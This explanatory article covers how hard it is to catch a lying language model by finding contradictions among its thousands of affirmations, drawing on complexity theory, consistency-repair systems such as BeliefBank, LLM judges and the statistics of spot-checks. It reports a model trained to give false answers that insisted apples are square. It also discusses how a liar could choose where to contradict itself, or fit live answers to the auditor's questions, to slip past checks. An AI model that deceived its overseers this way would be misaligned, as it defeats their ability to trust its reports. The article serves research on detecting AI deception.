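# Computational limits on detecting inconsistency in large sets of model affirmations

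## Why might a lie show up as a contradiction?

People who use language models often can't check each statement against the facts, but they can check whether the statements contradict each other. If a model answers yes to both "Is the warehouse empty?" and "Are there forty pallets in the warehouse?", a user can tell that at least one answer is wrong without visiting the warehouse. Deciding whether a large collection of statements can all be true together takes a great deal of computation. Past a certain size, anyone trying to catch a lying model by its contradictions can examine only part of the collection, and may miss the lie.

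All true statements describe the same world, so they cannot contradict one another, and a set of statements that contains a contradiction must include at least one falsehood. A model that affirms (answers yes to) only true statements will therefore never contradict itself, however many questions it is asked. A model that affirms a falsehood will meet further questions whose true answers conflict with it, and each time it must either give another false answer or contradict itself. This does not make contradiction a certain test for lying, since a false story can be coherent and a contradiction can come from an honest mistake.

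A lie differs from a mistake in that the model represents the statement internally as false. In the summer of 2023, Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues looked for behavioural signs of this by training language models against an automatic grader that marked false answers about fruit as correct. One of these models, a version of GPT-3.5, claimed that bananas are green. When the researchers asked it whether an artist should use a banana or an apple to add yellow to a still life, it suggested the banana, contradicting its earlier claim. In another scenario, about a child whose favourite colour was yellow, it suggested the apple, which was consistent with that claim. Repeating a question did not produce a contradiction. The model called apples square and, when the user asked whether it was sure, replied that they were definitely square. These single dialogues show little about how often such contradictions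 occur, but they suggest that a checker should ask different, related questions instead of the same one twice. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) makes a similar point about honest answers. On one fact, a model gave the same correct answer every time, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% when the surrounding context contained interfering material.

### One lie among 10,000 statements

Suppose a model has gone through a company's accounts and affirms 10,000 statements about them. All but one are true. The exception is a lie: "The company paid its supplier Hartley £40,000 on 3 March", when the money went to a director's brother.

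| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | A statement to which the model answers yes when someone asks whether it is true | "The company paid its supplier Hartley £40,000 on 3 March" |
| Consistent | Said of a set of statements that could all be true together; any other set is inconsistent | "Hartley is a supplier" and "Hartley has an office in Leeds" |
| Constraint | A rule that links a few statements | If a payment went to a supplier in March, it left from the current account |
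| Minimal inconsistent subset | A group of statements that cannot all be true, though the group becomes consistent if any one of them goes; its size is written *k* | "Hartley received £40,000 in March" and "Hartley received nothing in March" (*k* = 2) |
| Checker | The party that looks for contradictions with a limited budget | An auditor who can pay for 5,000 comparisons |
| Judge | The procedure, often itself a language model, that decides whether one small group of statements is consistent | A second model that reads three statements and answers "consistent" or "inconsistent" |
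| Commitment | The condition that the model fixes its answers before it learns which of them the checker will examine | The model hands over all 10,000 statements before the auditor picks any |

Minimal inconsistent subsets often contain more than two statements. Suppose the model also affirms two true statements, "Every payment to a supplier in March left from the current account" and "No payment of £40,000 left the current account in March". The lie is compatible with the first, since the £40,000 could have left from the current account, and with the second, since it could have left from another account. The two true statements are also compatible with each other. Only the three together are impossible (*k* = 3), so an auditor who compares statements two at a time will find no contradiction among them. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language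 Claim Sets*, treat this as the central weakness of fact-checking systems that look at claims singly or in pairs.

Every minimal inconsistent subset in the accounts must contain the lie, because all the other statements are true. But the auditor who finds the three statements above doesn't know that only one statement in the accounts is false. The auditor learns only that at least one of the three is false, and someone still has to check the bank records to find out which.

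The 10,000 statements might be written in a report, or they might be implicit, consisting of the answers the model would give to every possible question about the accounts. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) describes a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, so the model's answer to a question may depend on the context, and there may be no single implicit set of affirmations to examine.

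It is also harder to commit a model to its answers when the set is implicit. A report commits the model if the model delivers it before the auditor chooses what to examine. When the auditor asks live questions, the model can infer from each one where the auditor is looking and fit its next answer to the previous ones. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a guessing game in which one model receives ten numbers and must secretly choose one, and a second model tries to identify it through yes-or-no questions. The first model could answer without ever choosing a number, and the guesser would see no contradiction as long as at least one of the ten fitted all the answers so far.

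### Early systems: BeliefBank and Entailer

The language-model research behind these ideas studied errors rather than lies. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) wanted to give a question-answering model something like a stable set of beliefs. They asked it yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, covering 12,525 sentences in all, and stored the answers. They then added 2,612 constraints from public databases of common knowledge, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail" and "if X is a bird, X is not a fish". A constraint solver (a program that searches for an assignment of true and false that fits given rules) chose which answers to flip by looking for the assignment with the lowest total penalty. Each broken constraint added a penalty, and so did each flipped answer, with a larger penalty where the model had been more confident.

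The raw answers satisfied about 72% of the constraints that applied to them, and the repaired answers satisfied 96%. Accuracy also rose, from 69 to 86 on a 100-point measure. For instance, the model had affirmed both that a pine is a plant and that a pine is a vertebrate. It had also affirmed that a pine is a tree, so dropping "plant" would have broken further constraints, and the solver dropped "vertebrate" instead. The same procedure could also introduce errors. The model had correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but it had affirmed that rats catch mice and have tails, and enough weak evidence of this sort led the solver to the wrong answer that a rat is a cat. The solver detected conflicts well but was less reliable at choosing which answer to change. A checker who wants to identify the lie, rather than just detect that there is one, should expect the same difficulty. Not every violation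 counted in these percentages is necessarily a contradiction in the strict sense, because rules such as "dogs have tails" have exceptions.

*Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) took a different approach, choosing the answer it could best support with a chain of premises. It kept a step in a chain only if the model affirmed each premise and also affirmed that the conclusion followed from them. For example, the model gave an uncertain answer when asked whether a suit of armour conducts electricity, but it confidently affirmed that a suit of armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. These premises supported the answer that the armour conducts electricity. The paper defines a model as believing X if it answers yes to "Is X true?", which is in effect the definition of an affirmation.

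Entailer handled far fewer statements at a time than BeliefBank. Tafjord and colleagues tested it on 500 questions from one collection and 557 from another, with chains at most three levels deep. Each step typically had two premises, so a full chain held 14 statements beneath the answer (2 + 4 + 8), although the search for it could take six minutes per question. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model may affirm contradictory statements and that Entailer does nothing about it. A chain of affirmed premises shows that an answer fits some of what the model affirms, but not whether the model would affirm an equally good chain for the opposite answer.

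The successors to both systems have mostly tried to do without hand-made rules. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) combined the two approaches in a system called REFLEX. The model generated its own rules by explaining why each candidate answer might be true, and a solver then repaired the resulting graph of statements and rules, which had over 350 nodes and 80 constraints for each question. Consistency, by the same measure as in BeliefBank, rose from 86–88% to about 96%. According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), that measure became the usual one in this line of work. *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* instead trains the model itself to respect a given set of facts and rules. Both methods improve consistency but may make lies harder to catch, because removing a contradiction may remove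 the evidence and leave the falsehood. It is therefore better to check for lies in answers given before any repair.

More recent models are fairly consistent on simple facts but often contradict themselves when questions require deduction. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 12 models on city locations, medical indications and word definitions. The probabilities they gave to statements came close to obeying the rules of probability, with a median distance from coherence between 0.015 and 0.062. In *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) wrote 390 case files, each with five to eight linked questions that required deduction, and translated the models' answers into logic so that a solver could check them. The share of case files with consistent answers was 0.56 before their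 repair procedure and 0.94 after it. If models with no reason to lie contradict themselves in almost half of these case files, a contradiction is weak evidence of lying, at least where the questions require reasoning. It should be stronger evidence on simple facts, where contradictions are rarer.

### Hard to decide, too many to examine, never asked

The auditor faces three separate obstacles to finding the lie about Hartley, and solving one may not help with the others.

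Deciding whether a set of statements is consistent can be hard even when they are all stated precisely. In the worst cases, the time taken by every known method can grow exponentially with the number of statements. BeliefBank avoided this problem, despite having 12,525 sentences, partly because its constraints linked only sentences about the same animal or plant. This split the task into 85 separate problems of about 147 sentences each. A company's accounts are harder to split this way, because a single payment may affect a supplier, a bank balance, a tax return and a budget.

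Then there is the number of groups. Ordinary prose rarely comes with its constraints attached, and without them the auditor has to hand groups of statements to a judge. He and colleagues use a language model in this role and warn that its verdicts can vary with the format of the prompt and can get worse as more claims interact. The groups therefore have to be small, and there are a great many small groups. The number of groups of size *k* among *n* statements is

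*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)

which for *n* = 10,000 gives

- 49,995,000 pairs, and
- 166,616,670,000 triples.

Even if each verdict were easy, a judge giving one per second would take about 19 months to check the pairs and about 5,300 years to check the triples.

The remaining obstacle is that nobody may have asked the question that would expose the lie. Without the statement that no payment of £40,000 left the current account in March, the other 9,999 affirmations, including the lie, may be consistent, and no amount of computing will find a contradiction. REFLEX had a similar problem, even though it generated statements specifically to test its answers. When Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that it had got wrong, they attributed about 30% of the failures to a missing rule. For example, the system concluded that a human cannot survive the loss of a lung because it never generated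 the rule that a person with two lungs can live with one.

Asking more questions, though the obvious remedy, increases the number of combinations to check. Adding one affirmation to the 10,000 creates 10,000 new pairs and 49,995,000 new triples.

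## Why can't the whole set simply be checked?

An auditor could give a computer all 10,000 statements at once instead of comparing them in small groups. If the statements are precise, checking their consistency is a problem called satisfiability, or SAT. Each elementary statement becomes a variable that is either true or false, and each rule excludes some combinations of values. The set is consistent if at least one combination satisfies every rule, because that combination describes a possible world in which all the statements are true.

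Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, propose using language models to find inconsistencies in laws and government policy. They explain SAT with four variables and four rules:

- *w* is true or *x* is false
- *w* is true or *y* is true
- *x* is true or *y* is false
- *x* is true, or *y* is true, or *z* is false

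Five of the 16 possible combinations obey all four rules, and a person can find them by hand. But each new variable doubles the number of combinations. With 100 variables, a computer testing a million combinations per second would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years to try them all.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak used this doubling in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) to argue that rationality can't require a person to keep all their beliefs consistent. He imagined an ideal computer that checks one combination (one line of a truth table) in the time light takes to cross a proton. Checking about 138 logically independent beliefs would take it 20 billion years. This figure is roughly right. Light crosses a proton in a few times 10⁻²⁴ seconds, so the computer would check about 10⁴¹ lines in 20 billion years, which is the same order of magnitude as the 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines needed for 138 beliefs.

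Cherniak's figure applies to a machine that checks every line, but real solvers skip most of them. In the example above, a solver that sets *w* to false and *x* to true breaks the first rule, so it doesn't need to try values for *y* and *z* with that combination. Solvers can often handle far more than 138 variables, but nobody knows a method that always finishes in a reasonable time.

### Why inconsistency can be harder to prove than consistency

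If a set is consistent, anyone given a possible world in which all the rules hold can quickly confirm this by checking each rule in turn. Problems whose positive answers have a short, easily checked proof of this kind form the class NP. SAT is also NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly rewrite any other problem in NP as a SAT problem, so a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for all of them. A method is fast in this sense if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most researchers believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes this conjecture as often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

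No possible world satisfies an inconsistent set, so the sceptic needs some other reason to believe that every combination fails. In his lecture notes, the computer scientist James Worrell asks whether inconsistency also has short certificates, and he examines one candidate, a proof by resolution. Resolution combines two rules, one containing a variable and the other containing its negation. From "A or B" and "not A, or C", it derives "B or C". The proof is complete when it derives both a statement and its negation.

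The contradiction about Hartley has a very short proof of this kind. The lie and the rule about supplier payments together imply "£40,000 left the current account in March", which contradicts the third statement.

Other contradictions need much longer proofs. Suppose a model affirms that 11 employees each have their own parking space and that there are only 10 spaces. A person can see the contradiction by counting, but resolution works with individual employees and spaces. It needs 11 rules to state that each employee has a space and 550 to state that no two employees share one. The example is an instance of the pigeonhole principle, which is usually stated with pigeons and boxes. Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that as the number of pigeons grows, the length of the shortest resolution proof outgrows every polynomial. Worrell's notes give a proof that the growth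 is exponential.

These contradictions have short proofs in a stronger system called extended resolution, which also lets a proof introduce new variables as abbreviations. Haken notes that it can prove the pigeonhole principle in polynomial length. Many researchers expect that every proof system has some inconsistent sets that need long proofs, but no one has shown this. Even when a short resolution proof exists, finding one is hard in general, because telling sets with short proofs from sets with only exponentially long ones is as hard as SAT.

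Chvátal and Szemerédi (1988) found that random sets of rules can also require long proofs, even though they lack the regularity of the pigeonhole rules. They studied rules that each link a fixed number of variables, three or more, and let the number of rules grow in proportion to the number of variables. The shortest resolution proofs of inconsistency are then almost surely exponential in length. Virtually every complete solver in use is based on resolution, according to *A Dichotomy Theorem for the Resolution Complexity of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems*. Such a solver can't prove a set inconsistent faster than the shortest resolution proof allows.

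More rules make the proofs shorter. In *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF Formulas*, Beame, Karp and Pitassi gave an algorithm that almost certainly proves a random set of three-variable rules inconsistent in polynomial time once the set has about *n*²/log *n* rules, where *n* is the number of variables. For 10,000 variables, that is around ten million rules, ignoring constant factors. (Sets this dense are also promising for a checker who samples rules.) A company's accounts aren't random, so we can't use these results to predict how long a solver would take on them, but the results show that a contradiction doesn't have to be specially designed to require a long proof.

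Models also affirm things that don't fit into true-or-false variables. A model might state that a payment is 90% likely to be genuine, and the auditor would then need to know whether all such probabilities could hold together. This problem is also NP-complete. It is in NP because, if *n* probabilities are compatible, some mixture of at most *n* + 1 possible worlds produces them, and a sceptic can check that mixture.

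Statements about "every" and "some" can be even harder to check. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that full first-order logic, which allows such statements about unlimited collections of things, is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always determine whether a set of its statements is consistent. A search through all possible proofs will eventually find any inconsistency, but it may run forever on a consistent set. Accounts with a fixed list of payments avoid this problem because a statement about every payment can be replaced with a separate statement about each one, though this makes the set much larger.

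### Contradictions that small groups never reveal

An auditor without a list of precise rules has to rely on a judge's reading of small groups. The lie about Hartley was invisible in pairs and visible in threes, so the auditor might hope that groups of some modest size are always enough. An example from He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles*, the January version of their work on claim sets, can be extended to show that they aren't. Suppose a model affirms three claims about invoices A, B and C:

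1. Exactly one of A and B is genuine.
2. Exactly one of B and C is genuine.
3. Exactly one of C and A is genuine.

If A is genuine, claim 1 makes B a forgery, and claim 2 then makes C genuine. But then C and A are both genuine, which breaks claim 3. If A is a forgery, B must be genuine and C a forgery, so neither C nor A is genuine and claim 3 fails again. The three claims can't all be true, yet any two of them can:

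| Claim left out | A world in which the other two are true |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of A and B is genuine | A and B are genuine, C is a forgery |
| Exactly one of B and C is genuine | B and C are genuine, A is a forgery |
| Exactly one of C and A is genuine | C and A are genuine, B is a forgery |

The same thing happens in a ring of any odd number of invoices. The answers must alternate between genuine and forged around the ring, so with an odd number the last invoice clashes with the first. If the auditor removes any one claim, the ring becomes a chain and the clash disappears. A ring of 31 claims is therefore a minimal inconsistent subset with *k* = 31, and a judge who reads at most 30 claims at a time will find every group consistent.

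If the 31 claims are written as precise rules, a solver will find this contradiction almost immediately. It assumes that one invoice is genuine and follows the consequences round the ring, then does the same assuming that the invoice is forged. A contradiction may therefore be too large for the judge's groups and still be easy for a solver to prove.

In the later version of their paper, He and colleagues replace the ring with a larger construction. It has *N* items, *N* − 1 labels, and, for each pair of items, a claim that the two have different labels. With four directors and three offices, for example, there are six claims of the form "these two directors work in different offices". Any two of these claims are consistent with each other, but all six together are not. This is the pigeonhole principle again, so the same kind of contradiction can both escape a pairwise check and require a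 very long resolution proof.

A model judging consistency can sometimes detect signs of a contradiction before it has seen all the claims involved. Huntsman and colleagues asked two versions of ChatGPT to rate the consistency of pairs drawn from three claims, repeating each question 100 times: the Earth is flat, the Earth has a blue sky, and flat planets have red skies. The ratings were lower for the pair "flat planets have red skies" and "the Earth is flat" because the models inferred that the Earth would have a red sky. Those two claims are consistent with each other, so a low rating was strictly a mistake, though it was a useful hint of the contradiction among all three. ChatGPT 3.5 made a less useful mistake when it rated the pair "the theory of evolution has been conclusively demonstrated" and "the Earth is flat" 0 because one claim agreed with science and the other didn't, which confuses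 being false with being inconsistent.

### How many groups would a judge have to read?

In the abstract of the January version, He and colleagues state that verifying the consistency of a whole set takes exponentially many queries to a judge in the worst case. None of that version's theorems proves this, and the later version doesn't repeat it. The claim can't be true unless the judge is restricted, since one query would be enough if a perfect judge could read the whole set. The number of queries becomes a problem when the judge is reliable only on small subsets.

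Suppose the judge never errs on groups of up to *s* statements and can't be trusted with more. To rule out every contradiction of size *k*, the auditor has to make sure that every possible group of *k* statements appears together in at least one group that the judge reads. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of groups of size *k* among *n* statements. Each group of *s* statements contains C(*s*, *k*) of them, so the judge must read at least

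C(*n*, *k*) / C(*s*, *k*)

groups. With *n* = 10,000 and *s* = 30, this gives the following figures.

| Size of the contradiction (*k*) | Possible groups of that size | Minimum number of 30-statement groups | Time at one verdict per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49,995,000 | about 115,000 | 32 hours |
| 3 | 166,616,670,000 | about 41 million | 16 months |
| 4 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | about 15 billion | 480 years |

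For pairs, the auditor can get fairly close to the minimum by dividing the statements into 667 blocks of at most 15 and having the judge read every possible pair of blocks together. That takes 222,111 groups, about twice the minimum. Choosing each group based on earlier verdicts doesn't lower the minimum, because if the accounts are consistent, every verdict is the same and doesn't help the auditor choose the next group.

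The number of groups to try grows exponentially with the size of the set if the contradiction and the judge's limit are both large fractions of it. For example, if the set has 30 statements, the contradiction involves 15 of them, and the judge can read only 15 at a time, there are 155,117,520 groups to try. The January claim makes sense in a case like this.

Isolating a contradiction takes few queries when the judge can read groups of any size. In the later version, He and colleagues consider a set with exactly one hidden contradiction of size *k* and a perfect judge that answers "inconsistent" if a group contains the whole contradiction. Each answer can at best halve the number of remaining possibilities, so some cases require at least log₂ C(*n*, *k*) queries, which is 38 for a contradiction of three statements among 10,000.

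QuickXplain, an algorithm Ulrich Junker published in 2004, comes close to this minimum. It starts with a set that the judge has found inconsistent, puts half of the statements aside and has the judge check the other half. If that half is still inconsistent, the algorithm discards the statements it put aside. If it is consistent, the contradiction needs at least one of the statements put aside, so the algorithm divides those again while keeping the other half in every query. Keeping that half matters when the contradiction spans both halves, because neither would then be inconsistent alone. After finding the necessary statements on one side, the algorithm keeps them and searches the other side in the same way. It needs at most a constant times *k* log *n* queries, and *k* log₂ *n* is about 40 for *k* = 3 and *n* = 10,000.

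The difference between 40 queries and 41 million comes from the size of the groups. QuickXplain's first queries about the accounts would cover 10,000 statements and then 5,000, far too many for a judge who is reliable only up to 30. The algorithm also needs verdicts that agree with each other. Adding statements to an inconsistent set can never make it consistent, but a language model may find a contradiction among five statements and miss it among fifty, and QuickXplain would then search in the wrong place.

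Repeating each question could make the judge more reliable if its errors were independent. He and colleagues show in the January version that if each verdict is wrong with probability at most *e* < ½, the majority of *r* independent verdicts is wrong with probability at most exp(−2*r*(½ − *e*)²). With an error rate of 20%, 27 verdicts bring this bound below 1%. They warn that a language model's errors may be systematic, in which case repetition might not help. Their experiments use one verdict per query.

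### What happened with 30 claims

He and colleagues tested their method on sets of about 30 claims built from two fact-checking collections, VitaminC and FEVER. Each VitaminC set mixed 24 to 28 compatible claims with 2 to 6 planted contradictions, each between two claims. Each FEVER set mixed 14 to 18 supported claims with up to eight false claims and the evidence against them. They compared two ways of repairing each set. In direct judging, the model read all the claims in one prompt and returned the largest consistent subset it could find. In the alternative, QuickXplain isolated conflicts one at a time, using the same model as its judge, and a second step removed a small number of claims to resolve all the conflicts.

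Recall here is the share of the claims in the correct consistent subset that survived the repair. The two methods performed as follows with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as judge.

| Collection | Recall, all claims judged at once | Recall, conflicts isolated first |
|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 0.574 | 0.968 |
| FEVER | 0.984 | 0.958 |

On VitaminC, direct judging discarded over 40% of the claims it should have kept. The January version reports the same tendency for several earlier models, which removed large clusters of claims as soon as they detected a conflict. More elaborate prompts helped little, and taking a majority over several answers could make it worse, as when GPT-OSS-120B's recall fell from 0.876 to 0.475. Isolating conflicts doesn't always help, however. On FEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better without it.

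These scores measure repair, so an auditor can't read them as detection rates. Recall drops when a model discards too many claims, even if it detected every contradiction. Keeping every claim gives perfect recall without detecting any. Every VitaminC contradiction was also between two claims, so a reliable judge could have found them all by comparing the 435 pairs in each set.

An artificial dataset from the January version included conflicts among three statements, such as claims that A came before B, B before C, and C before A. Direct judging kept 99.3% of the claims it should have kept, but it also left in many contradictory claims, so only 51.5% of what it kept belonged in the correct subset. Isolating conflicts lowered the first figure to 87.8% and raised the second to 66.4%, still far below the 94% or more that the method reached on the other two collections. If larger contradictions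 caused the drop, the table above overstates how well the 30-statement judge would handle triples, though the datasets also differed in other ways.

### Which limit matters most in practice?

SAT is hard in the worst case, but many useful sets are much easier. Engineers who verify computer chips regularly use solvers on problems with millions of variables, and the solvers often finish because they can exploit the problems' structure.

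One kind of set that is easy to check contains only Horn rules, which have the form "if A and B are true, C is true" or "A and B are not both true". A computer can start from the known facts, add whatever follows from them, and stop when nothing new follows or two facts clash. The time this takes grows only in proportion to the total length of the rules. The rules that produced the contradiction about Hartley are Horn rules, as are BeliefBank's rules that dogs have tails and that birds are not fish. The method fails when a rule leaves alternatives open, such as "the payment went to Hartley or to one of two other suppliers", because the computer may then have to explore each alternative.

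Another easy case is a set whose statements interact only in small, loosely connected clusters. Researchers measure this with treewidth, which is low when a network of links resembles a tree and high when everything is linked to everything else. In their later version, He and colleagues show that if the treewidth of the conflicts is *t*, the smallest repair can be found in time proportional to 2^(*t* + 1), multiplied by a polynomial in the number of statements and conflicts. The exponential factor is a manageable 2,048 at a treewidth of 10, but at 100 it is about 2.5 × 10³⁰, which is far too large. Their method also requires a list of all the minimal inconsistent subsets, and finding those is much of the auditor's job. Huntsman and colleagues similarly warn that checking becomes infeasible if too many collections of claims are too heavily connected.

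Even without a favourable structure, the task is easy if the model has answered yes or no to every elementary question that the rules mention. A computer can then check the answers against each rule in turn. SAT is hard because some variables have no value yet, so the solver must search for values that satisfy the rules. An auditor who knows which rules apply can reduce this search by asking the model for the missing answers.

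*Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) tested whether language models could recover from text which propositions supported each other and which conflicted, using generated sets in which these relations were known. A separate program could then divide the propositions into accepted and rejected ones so as to respect the relations as far as possible. That division is also NP-hard, but an exact solution was always feasible at the sizes tested, so the result depended on whether the models had identified the relations correctly.

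A task that is easy for a solver may still be hard for a language model that answers at once. Huntsman and Thomas cite a theoretical result that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can't solve Horn satisfiability for inputs of every size unless two complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different are equal. The result doesn't cover models that write out intermediate steps. With enough steps, such models can in principle solve any problem that has a polynomial-time method, including Horn satisfiability. So it makes sense to use a solver for the logic where possible and a language model to translate prose into rules, as Salla and colleagues did with their case files.

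The auditor wouldn't have to check 41 million groups if a model translated each of the 10,000 statements once into a form that a solver could check for contradictions. But a mistranslation may introduce a false contradiction or hide a real one. Someone also has to supply the unstated rules, such as that one payment can't leave two accounts. For ordinary prose, the judge's errors and the missing rules are likely to cause problems long before the solver runs out of time. That may change if someone wrote the statements to make the solver fail.

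## What does a random spot-check guarantee?

An auditor who can't examine every group of statements can examine a random selection of them. Suppose that a fraction ε of all possible checks would fail, meaning that the statements in them contradict each other. One random check then passes with probability 1 − ε. If the model has committed to its answers and the auditor draws each check independently, all *m* checks pass with probability (1 − ε)^*m*. The auditor therefore finds at least one failure with probability

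1 − (1 − ε)^*m*

If one check in 1,000 would fail (ε = 0.001), 1,000 random checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one failure, and 2,995 checks have a 95% chance. At one verdict per second, 2,995 checks take about 50 minutes. The number of statements doesn't appear in the formula, so ten million statements need no more checks than 10,000 if the same fraction would fail.

But ε can be tiny. If only one of the 49,995,000 pairs is contradictory, the auditor needs about 47.5 million checks for a 95% chance of finding it, even without checking any pair twice. That would take 18 months, only a month less than checking every pair. The 5,000 comparisons the auditor can make have a 0.01% chance of including the contradictory pair.

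One lie can't make ε large among pairs, even if it contradicts every other statement. The lie about Hartley is in 9,999 pairs, or 0.02% of the total, and no other pair can fail if every other statement is true.

| Contradictory pairs in the accounts | ε | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| One pair in every 1,000 | 0.001 | 2,995 |
| The lie contradicts all 9,999 other statements | 0.0002 | about 15,000 |
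| The lie contradicts 100 other statements | 0.000002 | about 1.5 million |
| The lie contradicts one other statement | 0.00000002 | about 47.5 million |

### What a clean result means

Suppose 3,000 random checks find no contradiction. This would be unlikely if a large fraction of all possible checks would fail, so it puts an upper limit on that fraction, ε. For *m* checks, solving (1 − ε)^*m* = 0.05 gives a 95% confidence limit of approximately 3/*m*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit for 3,000 checks is therefore about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations. After 300 operations without a complication, the risk could still be as high as 1%.

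If 3,000 random checks all pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of checks would fail. If the true failure rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such audits would come back clean. The probability that the rate is below 0.1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely a low rate was before the audit.

A failure rate of 0.1% would still leave almost 50,000 contradictory pairs in the accounts. If 5,000 checks find no contradictions, the limit on that rate falls to 0.06%, or about 30,000 pairs, three times as many as a single lie could produce. Even if the lie contradicted every other statement, an audit of 5,000 pairs would miss it 37% of the time.

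*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests in which evaluators send a model adversarial prompts and count the harmful replies. A model that gives no harmful reply to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used test, could still give harmful replies to up to 0.57% of such prompts, or one in 174. Kaur recommends publishing that limit instead of reporting only that no harm occurred. A clean result also does little to distinguish one low rate from another, since it is 0.77 times as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%.

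The limit applies only to the kind of check the auditor sampled. Clean pairs put no limit on contradictory triples such as the one about Hartley, and random checks of supplier payments put no limit on contradictions in the tax returns. Kaur found a similar gap in safety testing, where the prompts in two well-known tests were more than three times as similar to each other as to ordinary users' queries. A liar that can choose where to contradict itself could exploit such a gap.

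The checks also have to be independent. Suppose the auditor picks 300 suppliers and makes ten checks on each. If one check on a supplier fails, the others on that supplier may be more likely to fail, so the auditor learns less from ten checks on one supplier than from ten checks on different suppliers. The usual correction divides the number of checks by 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ, where *b* is the number of checks per supplier and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 3,000 checks are equivalent to only about 1,600 independent ones. The limit on the failure rate roughly doubles, to 0.19%. Kaur notes that this calculation is an approximation.

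### Larger contradictions are harder to catch

The auditor could also check a random sample of the statements for contradictions. Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 of the 10,000 statements and a solver checks them perfectly. The solver can find a contradiction only if all the statements that form it are in the sample. Each statement has a one in ten chance of being drawn, so the sample includes a given contradictory pair about 1% of the time and a given contradictory triple about 0.1% of the time. In general, a sample containing a fraction *f* of the statements includes a given contradiction among *k* statements with probability close to *f*^*k*.

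| Share of statements sampled | Contains a given pair | Contains a given triple | Contains a given ring of 31 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | practically never |
| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | about 1 in 2 billion |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 4% |

For a 95% chance of including all three statements about Hartley, the auditor would have to sample 98.3% of the accounts.

Sampling statements can also be less likely to find a contradiction than sampling pairs directly. A sample of 1,000 statements contains 499,500 pairs, so it has the same 1% chance of including one particular pair as 499,500 random pairs would. But if the lie contradicts 100 other statements, the random pairs would include at least one of those contradictions about 63% of the time. The sample of statements would include one only about 10% of the time, because all 100 contradictions involve the lie and the sample usually leaves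 it out.

### When the judge makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the judge recognises every contradiction. If the judge misses some, the auditor needs more checks, but the task is otherwise much the same. When ε = 0.001, a judge who recognises 80% of contradictions raises the number of checks from 2,995 to 3,744.

False alarms are a bigger problem. With ε = 0.001, 3,000 checks include three inconsistent groups on average. If the judge wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of consistent groups, the auditor also gets about 30 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 11 is real. A perfectly consistent set would also produce about 30 alarms, so the auditor would almost never see a result with no alarms.

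*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on 700 random facts from the English Wikipedia. A language-model system searched for passages that contradicted these facts and flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed 23 as inconsistent. The other 21 were false alarms, a rate of about 3% among the 677 facts not confirmed as inconsistent. About half the flags were correct because at least 3.3% of the facts contradicted something else in Wikipedia. If only 0.1% had done so, the same false-alarm rate would have produced about 30 false alarms for every real contradiction.

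Re-checking takes little work because there are only about 33 alarms. If the second verdict were independent of the first and also had a 1% false-alarm rate, re-checking would leave 0.3 false alarms on average. But a judge that misreads a pair of statements once will probably misread it again. If the judge's error rate is *e* and the correlation between its errors on the same question is ρ, the probability that it repeats an error is *e* + ρ(1 − *e*).

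*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured this correlation by asking the same model several times which of two responses was better. The correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax models, so majority voting helped very little. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

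Judges from different companies share errors too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a similar task. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. If these correlations also held for false reports of contradictions, which neither experiment tested, re-checking the 30 false alarms would have the following effect.

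| Source of the second verdict | Correlation of errors | False alarms left out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge | 0 | 0.3 |
| A leading model from another company | 0.56 | 17 |
| The same MiniMax model | 0.664–0.706 | 20–21 |
| The same Qwen3 model | 0.944–0.972 | 28–29 |

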